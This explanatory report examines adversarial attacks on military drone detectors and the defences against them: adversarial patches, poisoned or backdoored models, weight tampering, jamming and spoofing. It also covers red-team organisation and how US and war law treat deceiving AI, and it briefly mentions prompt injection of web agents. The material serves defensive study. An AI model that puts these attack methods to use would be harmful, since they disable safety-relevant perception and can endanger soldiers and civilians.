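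The manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because the department considers test procedures for them immature. This excludes the learned navigation policy in the GPS-spoofing study described earlier. The manual's glossary also defines "extraction" as using AI to retrieve information from data, which differs from model extraction in NIST's sense. A tester who followed this definition literally might never try to steal a model's weights. The glossary's term "interrogation", which means querying an AI system for information, is closer to NIST's meaning.

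Other guidance covers tests done while a system is in development. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers AI. The department has a separate manual for cyber tests, according to Jamison's *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026). An intrusion that alters a model's weights could concern both AI and cyber testers, who might count the same failure twice.

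Few results from military field trials are public. In late 2023, the US, Britain and Australia tested robotic ground vehicles in South Australia under simulated electronic-warfare, electro-optical and navigation attacks (Cooper, 2024, *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*). A Pentagon official called the work "rigorous red teaming of our autonomous/AI systems". But such attacks can stop a vehicle whether or not a learned model makes an error, so a lower speed in such a trial would not by itself be evidence of a weakness in the AI.

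DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER results by early October 2026, although two of the ground-vehicle experiments should have taken place by then if the February start date is right. DARPA restricts publication partly because it thinks the findings could reveal how military systems perform. If it releases only ARTE scores, outsiders won't be able to tell a more damaging attack from a cheaper one. To do that, they would need P, T and C separately, along with the weights, number of runs and results of any controls.

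## What the distinction changes for defence

A drone with up-to-date software and a jam-resistant radio can still miss a lorry whose roof pattern fools its detector, because neither protection affects how the detector processes the image. Making the detector more robust does not stop an attacker from using a stolen password. The table lists common defences and the causes they address.

| Cause | Defence | How it works | An attack it can stop | An attack it leaves untouched |
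|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Patching | New software removes a known flaw | An over-long message that takes over the radio software | A login with a stolen password |
| Intrusion | Authentication | The drone obeys a command only with proof of who sent it | A forged order to land | An order from the operator's own hacked computer |
| Intrusion | Signed models | The drone checks a signature before loading the weights | Weights altered during an update | A poisoned model that the developers signed themselves |
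| Interference | Directional antenna | The antenna receives well from one direction and badly from others | A jammer off to one side | A jammer in line with the operator |
| Interference | Frequency changes | The link hops between channels in a secret order | A jammer fixed on one channel | A jammer strong enough to cover every channel |
| Interference | Inertial navigation | The drone calculates its position from its own motion sensors | A minute of satellite jamming | Jamming of the command link |
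| Model error | Adversarial training | The model trains on attacked pictures with correct labels | A roof patch like those in training | A decoy that would also fool a person |
| Model error | Certified robustness | A proof covers every patch up to a set size | Any patch of that size, on a picture the proof covers | A larger patch |
| Model error | Input checks | Software looks for signs of tampering before the model runs | A conspicuous patch | A pattern designed to pass the check |
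| Model error | Independent sensors | The software compares two kinds of sensor | A printed pattern that affects only the camera | An object shaped to fool both sensors |

For some attacks, the defender can both block the vector and limit the effect. If an intruder alters the detector's weights, a signature check can block the delivery, and if the check misses the change, a second sensor may still find the lorry. When the enemy paints a pattern on its own lorry, the defender has no delivery to block and depends entirely on the measures in the last four rows of the table.

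### Protecting the computers and the signals

To sign a model, developers compute a short digest from the weights file and sign it with a secret key. Before loading the file, the drone recalculates the digest and uses a public key to check it against the signature. Changing even one weight changes the digest, so an altered file fails the check. Because the check happens at loading, it misses any bits an attacker later flips in memory, unless the drone repeats it in flight. The signature also does not show that the training data were clean.

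Defences against interference improve the ratio of signal to jamming. In the earlier example, the jammer's signal reached the drone 20 dB stronger than the operator's. If the drone's antenna is 25 dB less sensitive in the jammer's direction than in the operator's, the operator's signal becomes 5 dB stronger than the jammer's. If the jammer then moves into line with the operator, the antenna receives both equally well, and the jammer's signal is again 20 dB stronger.

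Hopping between 50 channels forces an ordinary jammer to spread its power over all of them. Each channel gets a fiftieth of the power, a loss of 17 dB, which leaves the jammer only 3 dB ahead. A reactive jammer that finds each new channel quickly enough keeps its full advantage.

Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it by radio, but its errors grow quickly. A constant error of *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If *b* is 0.01 m/s² and there are no other errors, a drone's estimated position is off by 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. On a long flight, the drone needs another sensor to correct these errors, and a camera is the obvious choice when satellite signals are unavailable.

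### Input checks and attackers who adapt

Many input checks look for a suspicious region of the picture and blank it out or smooth it before the picture reaches the detector. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine such defences on 11 detectors, using patches that hide people. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. The average score was 30.7 with no defence and 76.5 with the best one, NutNet.

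Some of the other defences are too slow. PAD, which did almost as well as NutNet, took about 30 seconds per image. Even NutNet took 71 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds per frame that a camera running at 20 frames a second allows, and a drone's computer is probably slower than the laboratory's.

In that comparison, the attackers knew the detector but had not designed their patches to beat the defence. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the patch to defeat both. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could "substantially bypass existing defenses". PAD was among the exceptions, partly because it relies on a large, complex model that is difficult to attack, but it is far too slow for a drone in flight.

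*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten defences of this general type against adaptive attacks on the Faster R-CNN detector. One of them, which smooths areas where the brightness changes sharply, had raised the same type of detector's score from 46.4 to 80.6 in the test by Zheng and colleagues. In *PBCAT*, the detector scored 24.1 against attackers who knew about the smoothing, which was worse than the 37.3 it scored with no defence. The two experiments used different patches and settings, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the attackers' knowledge of the defence is the most likely reason for the reversal.

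### What adversarial training gains and costs

PBCAT is a form of adversarial training. During training, it adds small patches to the parts of objects where the detector's output is most sensitive, and faint noise to the whole image. The labels stay correct, so the detector learns to find the objects despite these changes. The table gives average precision for detecting people against attackers who knew the defence.

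| Defence | Ordinary photographs | Printed patch | Patterned clothing | Camouflage-style clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi, the best of the ten checks on patches | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Earlier adversarial training, faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The clothing results matter most for vehicles, since an enemy can paint a whole lorry as easily as its roof. None of the ten checks scored above 6.0 on either kind of clothing. PBCAT did far better, but a score of 60 still means many missed people or false reports. Its benefit also depended on the detector. With FCOS, a different detector design, the score against printed patches rose only from 53.9 to 58.0.

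Most of these tests added the patterns digitally. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the test harder for the defence, because printing and lighting usually weaken an attack. They also ran the detector on four videos of people wearing real patterned clothes, and it found them in most frames.

PBCAT reduced performance on ordinary photographs by less than one point. Adversarial training usually causes a larger loss in image classification, where the model names the main object in a picture. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On unaltered pictures, the robust classifiers were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and the kind of attack. The loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the robust models averaged 73.1% on ordinary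 pictures and 46.7% under attack. Finding people is probably easier than telling 1,000 kinds of object apart, which may explain why PBCAT lost so little. A drone that has to distinguish a military lorry from a civilian one could lose more.

Any figure for robustness also applies only to attacks of a given strength. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a robust classifier for small images correctly classified 92.1% of unaltered images. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, to 66.7% at 4 levels and to 43.5% at 8. An enemy who alters an object with paint is not limited to changes this small.

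### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a certain kind can succeed on a given picture, however the attacker adapts. In one common method, the software masks part of the picture with a blank square, runs the classifier, then moves the square and repeats until the square would have completely covered every possible patch at least once. If the classifier's answers disagree, the software gives a warning.

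Suppose a classifier labels an unaltered picture of a lorry "lorry" under every mask, and an enemy adds a patch that changes the label to "road". When a mask covers the whole patch, the result is identical to the unaltered picture under the same mask, so the classifier labels it "lorry". The software gives a warning because the two labels differ. This works for any patch small enough for a mask to cover.

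Earlier versions of this method could not certify about a quarter of ImageNet pictures, because covering part of the picture often changed the classifier's answer even without an attack. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) dealt with many of these cases by also using the classifier's confidence. For patches covering 2% of the picture, they cut the gap between ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1.

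The guarantee covers only a warning, so the drone still needs a planned response. If that response is to ask the operator, a jammer can block the request. Patch size is also a problem. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that certification failed for every ImageNet picture once the patch was 96 pixels wide. In an aerial frame of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a patch filling 2% of the image has 20,000 pixels, enough to cover a lorry 200 pixels long and 100 wide. A mask that covered the patch would then cover the lorry too, leaving the classifier nothing to recognise.

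Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences made for object detectors. Against a single patch on one detector, the better one scored 69.2, compared with 87.4 for NutNet and 32.2 with no defence. Both needed limits on the number and size of the patches. NutNet scored higher but offers no guarantee, so the choice between it and a certified defence depends on whether the defender expects an enemy who has studied the drone.

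### A second sensor

A second sensor helps only if the software gives it enough weight. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine camera and radar data. They disturbed one sensor at a time in recorded driving data, using blur and lens distortion for the camera. Object detection and distance estimates became much worse when the camera was disturbed, even though the radar data were intact. Disturbing the radar had much less effect.

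The models relied mostly on the camera because it supplies far more detail than radar, which returns only scattered points. The study recommends continuously estimating how reliable each sensor is and giving more weight to the more reliable one. It tested general disturbances rather than ones designed to exploit the models, so a targeted attack on the camera might do even more damage.

Some attacks affect several sensors at once. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports a study in which a single object deceived a camera, lidar and radar. It also describes a timing attack that delayed the lidar data by one frame. This cut a three-dimensional detector's score by 88.5% because the lidar and camera data no longer showed the same moment. Each sensor's data were accurate, so trustworthy timestamps could help where a more robust camera model might not.

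### Repairing and disclosing a weakness

Developers can fix the radio flaw described earlier by adding one check, because they can specify exactly which messages are dangerous. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for roof patterns that hide a lorry, because the patterns have no simple feature in common. A program that could always tell when the detector had missed a lorry would itself be a better lorry detector.

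Retraining moves the boundary between the detector's answers instead of removing a fault, and may create new errors elsewhere. Li and colleagues found that training on square patches alone gave almost no protection, even against patches. In another version, doubling the size of the training patches lowered the score from 78.3 to 63.4 against printed patches and from 50.8 to 24.6 against patterned clothing. Developers who retrain to stop one pattern therefore have to repeat the tests for all the others. The computing may be easier than the testing, since training PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards.

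*From Firewalls to Frontiers* calls such weaknesses "unpatchable" and compares them with Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, and with the insecure protocol that routes traffic between internet networks. In both cases, engineers fix known attacks and add protections that make new ones harder. "Unpatchable" is fair if it means that no complete repair exists, but partial repairs are still worth making. PBCAT, for example, raised one score from 0.2 to 60.2.

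The paper recommends recording a general weakness separately from each specific case of it. "Printed patterns can hide vehicles from this detector" would be one entry, and a particular pattern that works on version 3 another. Retraining might close the second entry but leave the first open. Otherwise, an operator who read that developers had fixed the pattern might assume the detector was now safe.

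Disclosure also becomes harder. Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and publishes the details once a patch is available. When no patch will fully remove the weakness, there is no obvious date to publish. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* suggests allowing more time and coordinating with more of the people affected, especially for openly released models. Many people can be affected because attacks often transfer between models and nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded. A useful notice could describe the conditions in which the detector fails and the precautions to take, without including a working attack pattern.

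Meanwhile, the owner has to decide what to do with the drones. Musser and colleagues expected organisations to leave more systems in service with known weaknesses and to concentrate on reducing the risk. They also warned that removing one model from a complex system can have effects that are hard to predict. Restricting the drones' use may be better than grounding the fleet. If the known weakness hides lorries, the drone could go on reporting the lorries it finds, but a commander should not treat an empty report as evidence that the road is clear. If the weakness creates false lorries, a person should confirm each detection before the drone acts on it.

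### Autonomy as an answer to jamming

A drone that can finish its mission alone doesn't need a command link, so jamming the link no longer stops it, but it must interpret the scene correctly without help. The war in Ukraine has pushed both sides towards this kind of autonomy. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, Valle (June 2026) reported that people still flew the drones by hand for most of the way, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch.

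In HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment describes this function, known as target lock. The operator picks out the target on the screen, and the software follows it if the link fails. The analyst says operators often lose the signal shortly before impact because of Russian jamming. Target lock also helps when there is no jamming, since a steep dive can break a drone's connection to its communication satellites.

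More recent reports describe software doing more of the work. *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone* (Zoria, 2026) describes a Ukrainian interceptor that detects and tracks its target and steers towards it, leaving the crew mostly to manage the closing speed. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) relays a Ukrainian adviser's account of drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. This makes them less dependent on satellite signals, but presumably more dependent on the ground still matching the images. Because these accounts come largely from one side in a war, they are better evidence that the systems exist than of how well they work.

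Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on when the software takes over. Suppose the link lasts to the end of 40% of flights, and an operator with a working link succeeds 90% of the time. Software succeeds 70% of the time, or 20% if the enemy has a pattern that fools the software but not the operator.

| Who controls the final approach | Success without the pattern | Success with the pattern |
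|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 36% | 36% |
| Operator, with software if the link fails | 78% | 48% |
| Software only | 70% | 20% |

These probabilities are invented, but the differences between the designs apply more generally. Software that takes over only after the link fails can hardly lower the success rate, because those flights would have failed anyway. A drone that always relies on software can do worse than one with no autonomy once the enemy learns to fool it. An enemy with both a jammer and a pattern that fools the software gains from using them together against a drone that uses software only as a backup, but needs only the pattern against one that always relies on it.

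The table shows how often attacks succeed, but not the harm done by failures. If a drone loses its link and crashes in a field, only the drone is lost, but a drone that selects the wrong vehicle may kill someone. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* gives this as a reason to keep operators involved, saying that an error during a long autonomous flight could turn the drone into a threat to friendly forces or civilians. Target lock reduces this danger because a person has already chosen the target and the software has to track it for only a few seconds. The drone still depends on perception, though, and the umbrella attack described earlier worked on drones that were already following a target.

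Some drones that steer by camera contain no learned model. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, relay doubts that the Russian KUB drone has the AI recognition its maker advertises. Its technical documents seem to describe a simpler system that locks on to contrast in the image. The account relies on secondary reports, but the distinction matters to any buyer because adversarial training would not protect a contrast tracker, which has no learned model to train. Smoke or a decoy could still defeat it.

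### Diagnosing a missed target

Suppose a drone flies over a road and returns, having reported nothing and never circled. Ground observers later confirm that a lorry was parked there in the open. The drone's owner wants to know whether the cause was an intrusion, interference, an attack on the model or an ordinary error. Four kinds of record would help to distinguish these causes.

| Record | Intrusion | Interference | Attack on the model | Ordinary error |
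|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal strength | Usually normal | Extra noise, or satellite signals that are suddenly too strong | Normal, unless the attacker also used a jammer | Normal |
| File integrity | Software or weights may differ from the signed release | Files match | Files match for a roof pattern, and also for a model poisoned before signing | Files match |
| Raw images | The camera's copy may differ from the copy the detector received | Bands, blank frames or the wrong road | A visible lorry, perhaps with an unusual pattern or emblem | A visible lorry, or one partly hidden by shade or fog |
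| Model confidence | May change abruptly with no change in the scene | Falls as the picture gets worse | Falls when the pattern comes into view | Also low for similar lorries in similar conditions |

No single row is enough to identify the cause, so the order of the checks matters. Investigators should first compare the images with a map. If the images show a different road, the detector correctly reported no lorry, and the fault is in the navigation. A spoofed receiver could explain this even if the position log looks perfect.

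If the drone was over the right road, the next step is to compare the software and weights with the signed release. Either an intruder or a failed update could cause a mismatch. An intrusion is still possible if the files match, because an attacker can alter data in memory without changing the files.

Investigators can then run the recorded images through a clean copy of the detector on another computer. They need two sets of images, one saved at the camera and one saved just before the detector. If the clean copy finds the lorry in the first set but misses it in the second, something altered the images between the camera and the detector. If it finds the lorry in both sets but the drone's own copy missed it, the problem was in the drone's computer. If it misses the lorry in both, the cause is in the scene, the camera or the model.

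The last group is the hardest to divide, because a roof pattern and an ordinary error leave almost identical records. In both cases the signals are normal, the files match, a person can see the lorry and the detector's confidence is low. Covering parts of the recorded picture may help, as masks do in a certified defence. Suppose the detector finds the lorry in 2 of 50 recorded frames, in 46 when investigators cover the roof with plain grey, and in 3 when they cover an equal area of road instead. The roof pattern then almost certainly caused the misses, but it might have done so by accident, as a company logo or the shadow of a fence could. The same pattern on several enemy lorries would be stronger evidence of an attack.

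A poisoned model needs a different comparison, because the supposedly clean copy is poisoned too. Investigators could run the images through a version trained before the suspected tampering, or add the suspected emblem to pictures of other lorries. If the current detector misses those lorries and the older one finds them, investigators have reason to examine the training data closely.

The cause may also be a combination of an attack and natural noise. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), a patch designed for other models lowered Faster R-CNN's score only from 36.9 to 33.6, but the same patch with natural image noise lowered it to 20.9. These scores don't include one for noise alone, so they don't show how much the patch contributed to the larger fall. An investigator with one bad flight has the same problem and would need to rerun the images with the patch covered and the noise left in.

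Most of these checks are possible only if the designers planned for them. Many detectors discard low confidence scores, which an investigator needs after a miss. Video compression can blur away a fine pattern or the traces of interference. An intruder who controls the flight computer can rewrite its logs, so the records should go to a separate device that the computer can add to but not erase. If a drone doesn't return, investigators have only the data it transmitted, and a jammer may have cut off the transmission before the failure.

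## Whether attacks on AI need their own teams and legal category

A drone might fail to detect a lorry because an intruder altered its detector's weights, or because the enemy laid a patterned sheet over the lorry. Imitating both attacks takes people who can break into a network and machine-learning specialists who can design the sheet, and an existing cyber or machine-learning team might have only one of these skills. Researchers and government agencies disagree about how to organise this work. Lawyers also have trouble deciding how to classify the attacks, because the intruder has plainly broken into a computer and the enemy with the sheet has not touched one.

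### One red team or two

*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which comes mainly from Carnegie Mellon University and its Software Engineering Institute, argues that cyber and AI red teams should merge, with either kind of team recruiting specialists from the other field. The paper cites a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team that exploited an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning a system for ordinary flaws or exploiting one. Published papers don't fully reflect practice, since the owner of a hacked system may not want the details made public, but secrecy alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

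The paper notes that attackers ignore the line between AI and other software. Cyber teams also have decades of procedures and tools that AI teams lack, and the paper argues that extending these would probably be cheaper than starting again. It adds that cyber red-teaming adapted to the internet, cloud computing and internet-connected devices without splitting into separate fields.

AI teams could borrow the rules of engagement that a red team and a system's owner agree before a test. The rules set out what the team may attack, which adversary it is imitating, what it must not damage and when it may publish. They can also legally protect testers who act in good faith. For a test of the patterned sheet, they might confine the drone to a closed range and specify who learns about the pattern first. In the paper's example of poor coordination, researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training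 data from its models and OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

The paper argues that AI weaknesses that no update can fully remove do not call for a separate discipline, because cyber specialists already manage a few flaws of this kind. It accepts that AI fails in unfamiliar ways. Nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads source code, and some failures appear only in rare situations. But it treats these differences as reasons for cyber teams to learn new techniques.

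The paper also presents the opposing view that AI and ordinary software differ in kind. On this view, AI weaknesses need their own disclosure centres and reward schemes, and forcing them into cybersecurity while the field is changing rapidly would impose the wrong structure. The paper argues in reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities don't, because adversaries follow the path of least resistance. This doesn't follow. An enemy may be willing to use either a stolen password or a patterned sheet, but the two require different skills and repairs. The paper's better reply is that components that are secure separately can be vulnerable together. If an intruder steals the detector's weights to design the sheet, a team that tests only the network or only the detector won't discover how well the combined attack works.

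### Is AI just software?

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber agency, takes a similar position for a simpler reason. Lai and Spring write in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that "AI is a type of software system". In *AI Red Teaming*, a CISA post from November 2024, Spring and Bawa class AI red-teaming as part of AI testing, and AI testing as part of the software testing that engineers have practised for more than four decades. They accept that AI needs some tools of its own but warn organisations against setting up parallel processes.

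Spring and Bawa argued that the features said to make AI special already existed in other software. Software could already kill people in the 1980s, when faults in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The software in car brakes already has to handle slippery roads and unexpected pedestrians. A small change in input can also drastically change how ordinary software behaves. In 2021, changing one or a few bytes in a network message could give an attacker control of a machine running NGINX, a popular web server.

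The NGINX example is the closest to evasion, because in both a small change has a large effect. But it involved a specific software flaw, whereas the linear classifier described earlier can be fooled even if it contains no programming mistake. The brake example is less helpful, because engineers can estimate how often roads are slippery and design for that, while an enemy chooses a pattern because the detector fails on it. The risk therefore can't be estimated from how rarely the pattern occurs by chance.

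Lai and Spring conceded part of this point, describing inputs designed to cause misclassification as "practically different" from usual input-checking problems. But they considered AI-specific problems important mainly when the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker can also change a model's output by taking over the computer running it. That priority makes sense for a badly protected online service but less so for a drone with an encrypted link, because the enemy may find it much easier to cover its own lorry than to break into the drone's systems.

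### How separate DARPA's team would be

DARPA wants a dedicated AI red team to fill the gap in operational testing described earlier. The team would combine contractors with different skills, so it differs from the separate discipline that *From Firewalls to Frontiers* opposes. For the same reason, DARPA told a bidder in answer 94 that a group with only offensive cyber skills "would definitely be competitive" for a SABER contract.

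In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise AI red-teaming for concentrating on flaws in models, especially generative ones. Their objection is to AI teams' narrow focus, and it doesn't support keeping those teams separate. They cite CISA's position with approval and want AI teams to draw on cybersecurity's experience. They would extend red-teaming to seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement, and bring in policy specialists, ethicists and experts in the system's intended use.

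At the first stage, the team would ask whether the job needs AI. For example, it might ask whether a detector should be able to start the drone circling without a person's approval. Cyber and machine-learning specialists could both miss that question if they were told only to break the system. Majumdar and colleagues also warned that cyber methods might not transfer fully to AI, because AI systems behave probabilistically and have complicated social effects. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* presents a more confident view on this point, though neither paper tested it.

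Much of the dispute is therefore about labels. None of these authors wants a team that tests only the model, and SABER's "AI red team" could have the same members as a "cyber red team" with added AI specialists. But they disagree about what to test first and what counts as success. Suppose a team has one week with the drone and on the first day finds the missing length check in its radio software.

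- Under CISA's priorities, the team should deal with the ordinary flaws before anyone designs a patterned sheet.
- Under the approach in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, it should work on whichever attack the likely enemy would find most useful.
- Under SABER's rules, it could use the flaw to reach the detector but would get no credit for using it to crash the drone.

SABER's rule suits an experiment that isolates the risk from AI. An owner deciding whether the drone is ready for use would learn more from the second approach, in which both the radio and the detector are in scope and testers choose between them by risk. Nobody appears to have compared merged and separate teams on the same system, so the case for either still rests on argument and analogy.

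### Deception and unauthorised access

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) examines whether it covers people who deceive a model without breaking into anything. One provision prohibits obtaining information by accessing a protected computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Another prohibits knowingly causing "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Courts have applied the broad term "protected computer" even to mobile phones, so it would almost certainly include a drone's computer.

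Altering the drone's weights is the easiest case to classify legally. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and sends commands that corrupt the model falls under the second provision, and also under the first if the intruder copies any data.

The patterned sheet is harder to classify. Calo and colleagues considered a similar case, in which the founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs so that a competitor's cars mistake them for speed limit signs. A prosecutor could argue that the sign transmits false information to the car and that people may die as a result. Courts have interpreted "transmission" broadly where public safety was at stake. In United States v. Mitra, the court applied the term to a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch centre, so some jamming is also computer crime under US law.

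The founder's lawyer could reply that the founder bypassed no security measure and that, unlike a flood of hostile network traffic, a change in the scenery is not a transmission. The car's camera took in the scene as its designers intended. The lawyer could also cite United States v. Kane, in which a gambler found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it register him as the winner. According to Calo and colleagues, the court refused to hold him liable under the Act because he had not bypassed any protection. The ruling is unpublished, which limits its value as a precedent.

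Calo and colleagues concluded that the law was unclear, and that reading it too broadly or too narrowly would cause problems. If defacing the sign is hacking, it is hard to explain why wearing make-up that defeats face recognition isn't. The Act requires no minimum harm for some government computers, so someone who wore such make-up past an airport security camera might commit an offence. Researchers would also be at risk, because the Act has no exemption for them. SABER's red team has permission to attack its targets, but an academic who tested a patterned sheet on a stranger's driverless car would not have permission.

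If deceiving an AI system doesn't legally count as hacking, manufacturers may have less reason to defend against it. Calo and colleagues suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, which already takes action against companies with poor security, could treat a product that is too easy to deceive as unfair to consumers. The commission could do this without deciding whether deception is hacking. They also recommended clarifying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and exempting research into AI's resistance to attack from it.

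Later rulings have dealt with access, but not with deceived models. According to PYMNTS's summary of Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not if they misuse data they were already entitled to use. A bribed labeller with permission to edit the drone's training data would therefore probably not violate the access provision by entering false labels, though the damage provision might still apply.

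In March 2026, a federal judge ordered the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping assistant out of Amazon users' accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that the judge thought Amazon was likely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The Ninth Circuit appeals court later vacated the order, finding that users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's site, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). The assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered it critical that Perplexity never communicated directly with Amazon's servers.

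The same reasoning might help someone accused of hacking a drone with a patterned sheet. The sheet sends no message to the drone's computer, and the drone's camera collects the image. If access depends on whose machine communicates with the target, the owner of the sheet has not accessed the computer. But a prosecutor could still rely on the damage provision, which depends on transmission.

As of early October 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether deceiving a model violates the Act, and Congress does not appear to have amended it to cover deception. The gap now affects AI agents that read web pages for their users, as well as cars and drones. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that an attacker can take control of such an agent with a sentence on a web page, without stealing a password, and that cybercrime law does not deal with this well. The same problem would arise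 if a drone obeyed the words "LAND HERE" on a roof.

### Ruses and attacks in war

The law of armed conflict governs what a soldier may do to an enemy drone. It defines an "attack" as an act of violence, and lawyers increasingly judge whether an act is violent by its effects. A computer file or a sheet of cloth can therefore be the means of an attack if it leads to death, injury or destruction. Many effects of attacks on AI, such as making a drone fly past a lorry, do not meet this standard.

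Deceiving the enemy is generally a lawful ruse. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (*International Review of the Red Cross*), compares tricks against AI with smokescreens and thermal camouflage. No treaty deals specifically with such tricks, so he works from existing rules. If a ruse makes an armed drone hit a house, the side that sent the drone is normally responsible, as it would be for a bomb that went astray because of false information. But the deceiver may also be carrying out an attack through the enemy's weapon. Kwik would decide between these interpretations based on the harm the deceiver intended or could reasonably foresee. The table applies his five categories to an armed drone.

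| What the deceiver wants | Example | Is the deceiver making an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The drone fires on its own side | Altered weights make it mistake its owner's tanks for the enemy's | Yes |
| The drone fires on civilians | A patterned sheet makes a bus look like a missile launcher | Yes, and the attack is unlawful |
| The drone wastes its shots, no matter where | Patterned sheets make it see tanks all over a town | Yes, if the deceiver could reasonably foresee the harm |
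| The drone makes errors of any kind | Altered weights make its detector less accurate | Yes, if the deceiver could reasonably foresee the harm |
| The drone misses the deceiver's forces | A patterned sheet hides a lorry | Usually not |

Hiding a lorry under a patterned sheet is therefore normally a ruse. Kwik mentions a broader interpretation, under which hiding the lorry could be an attack if it did enough damage to the enemy's military capacity. He thinks this interpretation would make little practical difference, because hiding things puts few additional civilians in danger. That assumes the drone does not fire when it finds no target. If the drone is likely to fire instead at whichever other vehicle on the road looks most like a lorry, which may be a bus, a deceiver who knows this could foresee the harm to civilians.

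Altering the weights so that the detector misses lorries has the same legal result as the sheet. The break-in makes the hacking case easy under US law, but here it doesn't affect whether the act is an attack. Timing does, because an intruder who makes a detector more likely to fire, months before its owner decides where to use it, can't know which civilians will be nearby. Kwik therefore considers poisoning less likely than other methods to be an attack. A backdoor is the most likely, because the adversary chooses when and where to show the trigger.

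If deceiving a drone counts as an attack, the deceiver has the same duties as someone firing a weapon. They must check that whatever the misled drone will strike is a lawful target, take feasible steps to protect civilians, such as waiting until few are nearby, and cancel if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. If the deception is not an attack, they don't have to weigh civilian harm in this way, but they must still take constant care to spare civilians, so they could not knowingly make a drone fire into a crowded street.

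In both cases, the owner must monitor the drone, intervene if it starts to endanger civilians and make it resistant to tricks in general, even when the enemy has broken the rules. Kwik limits the owner's responsibility to tricks that the owner could foresee and identify. A military that trained its detector on unchecked data would therefore be more to blame for a poisoned model than one that took every reasonable precaution but missed a well-hidden backdoor.

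Kwik's position is stricter than the *Oslo Manual* (2020), a non-binding statement of the law by a group of experts. Under the manual, someone becomes responsible for a weapon's use by taking it over or by interfering with it to make it fire on civilians or indiscriminately. Someone who interferes with it and only foresees that it will fire indiscriminately may break other rules but does not take on an attacker's duties. Kwik would impose those duties, because the drone's owner often can't detect a pattern before it works. The deceiver may then be the only person able to protect the civilians.

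Kwik confines his proposal to AI, but his reasoning could also apply to older kinds of deception. He cites British intelligence in the Second World War, which sent Germany false reports that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods instead of military targets. The Germans could not detect the deception in time either. If the British foresaw where the bombs would fall, Kwik's argument would seem to make them responsible for an attack on their own civilians.

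Some deceptions are unlawful even if nobody fires a shot. One is perfidy, which means gaining an advantage by falsely claiming legal protection, for example by posing as a civilian or a Red Cross worker. Kwik is inclined to think that using a patterned sheet to make a detector label a military lorry "ambulance" is not perfidy, despite the resemblance, because in his view the rule concerns the deception of people, and a machine only executes its programming. The argument for perfidy is stronger if a human operator sees the label and cancels the strike.

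Intent may also be easier to establish for altered weights than for a sheet. An intruder who rewrites the weights so that the detector labels a military lorry "ambulance" has chosen that label, whereas someone who lays out a sheet may know only that the drone no longer reports a military lorry.
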